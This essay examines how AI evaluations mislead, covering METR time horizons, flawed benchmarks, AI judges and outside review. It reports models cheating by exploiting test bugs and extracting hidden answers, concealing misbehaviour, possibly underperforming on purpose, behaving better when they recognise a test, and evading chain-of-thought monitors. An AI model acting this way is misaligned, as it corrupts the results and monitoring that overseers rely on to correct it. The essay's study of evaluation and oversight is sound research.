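METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes a well-known measure of how long a task they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

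METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

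In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The larger suite has 31 tasks that take a person at least 8 hours, but only five of those take at least 16. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Suppose a model solves all five of the longest tasks. By the calculation used earlier for model organisms, its true success rate on tasks of that length could still be as low as 55%. Its horizon is probably above 16 hours, but the result gives almost no information about how far above. Running each task six times doesn't help much. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so a second attempt at the same task adds much less information than a new task would.

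Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

Errors in the human times also matter more when a model's 50% horizon is near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite. These errors tend to flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

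The range is also limited in subject matter. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of roughly 7 to 18 minutes on the visual tasks.

### Three scores for one model

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

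| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the last is too high if it could not. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

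METR therefore instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable second method, since it doesn't depend on how METR scores cheating in its own suite. But the benchmark scores came from the model's developer, and a model that cheats in one suite may cheat in others.

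The three figures also depend on finding the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. Unflagged cheating counts as success, and reviewing a random sample of the unflagged runs would show how common it is. A more direct remedy is to repair the faulty tasks and run the model on them again, although a capable model may find new faults.

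### Longer tasks and real work

The obvious way to extend the range is to add harder tasks. METR did so in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes far longer tasks than the old one and more open-ended tasks whose results a computer cannot check. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

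Adding longer tasks helps to measure models that are too capable for the old suite. Adding open-ended tasks tests whether scores on well-defined problems predict performance on other kinds of work, which longer programming problems could not show.

Trying models on real work is another way to check a capability evaluation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its own capabilities index. A high rank on the index is still evidence that a model is better than its rivals, but Hong's result shows that an employer cannot use the index to determine whether a model is good enough.

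Naam makes a broader case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of task that models could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect, in which researchers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. This makes data from actual work valuable, but the comparison changes the tasks, the people setting them and the definition of success at once. It is therefore good evidence that the benchmark overstates performance at work, but weaker evidence of how much each difference contributes to the gap.

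### Faulty items that weak models never reached

A few bad questions matter little in a test that most models fail, but they can dominate the results once models are strong. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems mentioned earlier. These were the 27.6% of the set that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16.4% of the whole set.

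Suppose those are the only flawed problems, their tests reject every correct solution, and they are otherwise as hard as the rest. If a model can solve a fraction *a* of all the problems and a fraction *f* are flawed, it will score *a* × (1 − *f*).

| Problems the model can really solve | Score | Share of its failures due to flawed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 7% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% | 79% | 76% |

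The flaws matter little for the weakest model, but mistakes in the test account for three quarters of the strongest model's apparent failures. No model could score above about 84% without passing some flawed tests, either by luck or because it saw the official solution in training. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems. Under these assumptions, a score well above 84% would be a reason to suspect memorised answers.

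An expert audit is a useful second method because experts read the question and the solution, while an automatic test checks only what its author thought to check. Even specialist material needs such an audit. Epoch AI's June 2026 correction of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems, dealt with errors in 42% of them.

The errors that experts find depend on which items they examine. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which is the right place to look for tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient will mostly be among the problems that models pass. The 59.4% is therefore not an estimate for the whole set, and it doesn't show how many wrong solutions the tests accept. Auditing only the questions where several strong models disagree with the answer key would also be risky, because models often make the same mistakes. A random sample of all the items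 avoids both problems, but experts then have to examine many items that are fine.

People can also review the work itself. Code can pass every automatic test and still be hard to maintain, or leave out part of what the user asked for. METR reports that AI agents score substantially lower when researchers grade their work as a whole than when an algorithm grades it.

A review should include some of the code that failed the tests. Suppose 70 of 100 pieces of code pass, and reviewers would accept half of those and a fifth of the 30 that failed. Then 41 of the 100 are acceptable. Someone who reviewed only the passes would report 35, and someone who trusted the tests would report 70. Reviewers may also reject working code because of its style, so it helps to mix in human-written code without telling them which is which.

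The setup can be faulty even when the task is sound. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it did not give them login credentials.

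The results are therefore stronger evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold inside a network than of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version. The perfect record also means that Zero Energy has reached the limit of what it can measure. Engadget quotes AISI's view that the models' abilities probably exceed what the test showed. All the attempts took place on the same network, so they show that the models succeed reliably there but cover only one kind of case.

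### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. One attempt to measure it used Anthropic's autoencoders, which gave the 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

A model can look safer only because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of those it does not. If it recognises 80% of its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1.8%. If its successor recognises all of them but is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 1%, while the rate in ordinary use stays at 5%.

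OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Thezvi expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. That would follow if the newer model's greater awareness of being tested made it behave better during tests. If that awareness has no effect on behaviour, equal scores could mean the two models are about equally aligned. Developers can't tell which is true from the scores alone, so they need another source of evidence.

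The most direct second method is to compare how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often it does so in ordinary use, whether by real users or by the developer's own staff before release. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use with revealing several incidents. But serious misbehaviour may be rare. If it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, investigators would have to examine about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. They would need an automatic detector to search that many, and its false alarms could greatly outnumber the real cases. Some situations, such as an opportunity to sabotage a successor, may hardly ever arise in ordinary use.

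Developers can also make their tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. If a model behaves worse in the realistic version, it may have behaved better in the original because it suspected a test. It may also be responding to some other change, since realistic scenarios tend to be longer and messier. Another risk arises when developers revise a scenario until the model stops mentioning a test. Some revisions will stop the model from mentioning its suspicion without removing it, and a developer who looks only at the model's written reasoning can't distinguish these from revisions that remove the suspicion.

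Internal readings can help tell these apart because they may detect signs of suspicion that don't appear in the model's written output, though they may also reflect only a test's familiar format. The three checks are most useful together. If a model misbehaves more in realistic tests, internal readings of suspicion fall in the same tests, and the higher rate of misbehaviour matches the rate in ordinary use, it is hard to explain all three results by a fault in a single method.

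A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. Thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests, and worries that it may have underperformed deliberately. A small drop could equally be noise or a side effect of training. Still, when a generally stronger model does worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, the result is worth checking, for instance by seeing whether the model shows the same knowledge in ordinary scientific work.

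### Rerunning a test on another harness

Evaluations usually run a model inside a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, passes messages back and forth and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. Changing the harness while keeping the model and the tasks the same shows how much of a score depends on the harness.

Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond the model's ability.

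Both figures are useful. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its score is better for comparing models. For safety, developers usually want to know the most a model can do, because a user or an attacker can choose the best harness available. A low score on one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

A harness can also inflate a model's score if its designers tune it to a particular test. The score may then reflect their knowledge of the puzzles, and will fall when the same harness is used on a different set. METR reduces this risk by choosing and adjusting its harness on a small group of tasks, then measuring the model on a separate, larger group.

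Changing the testing setup sometimes makes little difference. When METR moved to new testing infrastructure in January 2026, it attributed only a relatively small part of the change in its time horizons to the move, and most of the rest to the new tasks and random noise. Testers have to measure the effect for each suite and model. They should also check for changes in behaviour as well as ability, since METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

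### Rerunning a test with an outside evaluator

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result that an outside evaluator may not share. Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and invited METR to examine the claim. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, after 11 weeks inside the company, estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

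This apparent contradiction is uncertain because METR's estimate is for a later date, covers progress on tasks that are easy to measure, and includes causes other than AI. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast, which is just below the threshold, and the range extends well to either side. The visit was still useful because it showed how uncertain Anthropic's claim was.

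METR also relied on Anthropic for much of its data. One of its main pieces of evidence was Anthropic's own test scores for its models, including three unreleased ones. An outside analyst can catch a biased reading of such scores, but any fault in the tests will carry over into the analyst's conclusions. Running the models on tests that Anthropic did not choose would be a more independent check.

Readers have even less information. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Some critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

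METR discloses similar limits in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. It signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If companies can block publication, unfavourable results may be missing even when all the published results are accurate.

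### AI judges on work that people cannot grade

People take a long time to review long pieces of work, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it. They usually compare the model's grades with human grades on a sample, and use the model alone if the two agree. But the sample tends to consist of items that people can grade quickly and confidently, and the model is most needed for items that they can't.

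Suppose researchers check a judge on 200 items, 180 of them easy and 20 hard. The judge agrees with experts on 98% of the easy items and 14 of the 20 hard ones, so its agreement is about 95% overall but only 70% on hard items. Because there are only 20 hard items, the true figure for them could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. A researcher who relied on the 95% figure and used the judge only on hard items would expect far fewer mistakes than it makes. The judges of web tasks described earlier similarly did worse on long records.

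METR's November update offers some evidence on harder material. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No computer can mark such arguments, so the standard depends on human judgement, and a model that departs from it is not always wrong. Even so, a developer who wants an AI judge to assess open-ended research should not assume that its record on code or maths carries over.

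Researchers can test judges on items that are hard to grade if they can get the correct answers in a way the judge cannot. For example, they can plant a subtle error in a long proof or program, use a forecast whose outcome they already know, or give human experts several days and access to the original data. These items still may not resemble work that no person can assess, and an error planted by a person may be easier to spot than one a strong model makes.

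Giving the judge a narrower job also helps. In METR's search for cheating, language models help flag runs, but people make the final decision. This limits the harm from false alarms but doesn't address cases the judge misses.

### A check that may expire with the next model

A chain-of-thought judge can be accurate on one model and fail on its successor because it depends on how the model writes out its reasoning. After reporting the decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to the system card thezvi quotes. The judge's high scores on lies told by earlier models are therefore not enough to justify using it on these newer ones.

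Thezvi expects that this kind of monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when given the model's actions as well as its reasoning. To find out how much the reasoning contributes, developers could take known cases in which the record of actions establishes what the model did, and run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and the reasoning. If the second catches no more than the first, the reasoning adds nothing for that model, however much it helped with the previous one. Developers would need to repeat the comparison with each new model, and after any training that might change how it reasons.

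A fall in alarms is hard to interpret without such a test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. But catching open misbehaviour is limited evidence that a monitor would catch careful concealment. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, which would require deep access to a company's internal systems.
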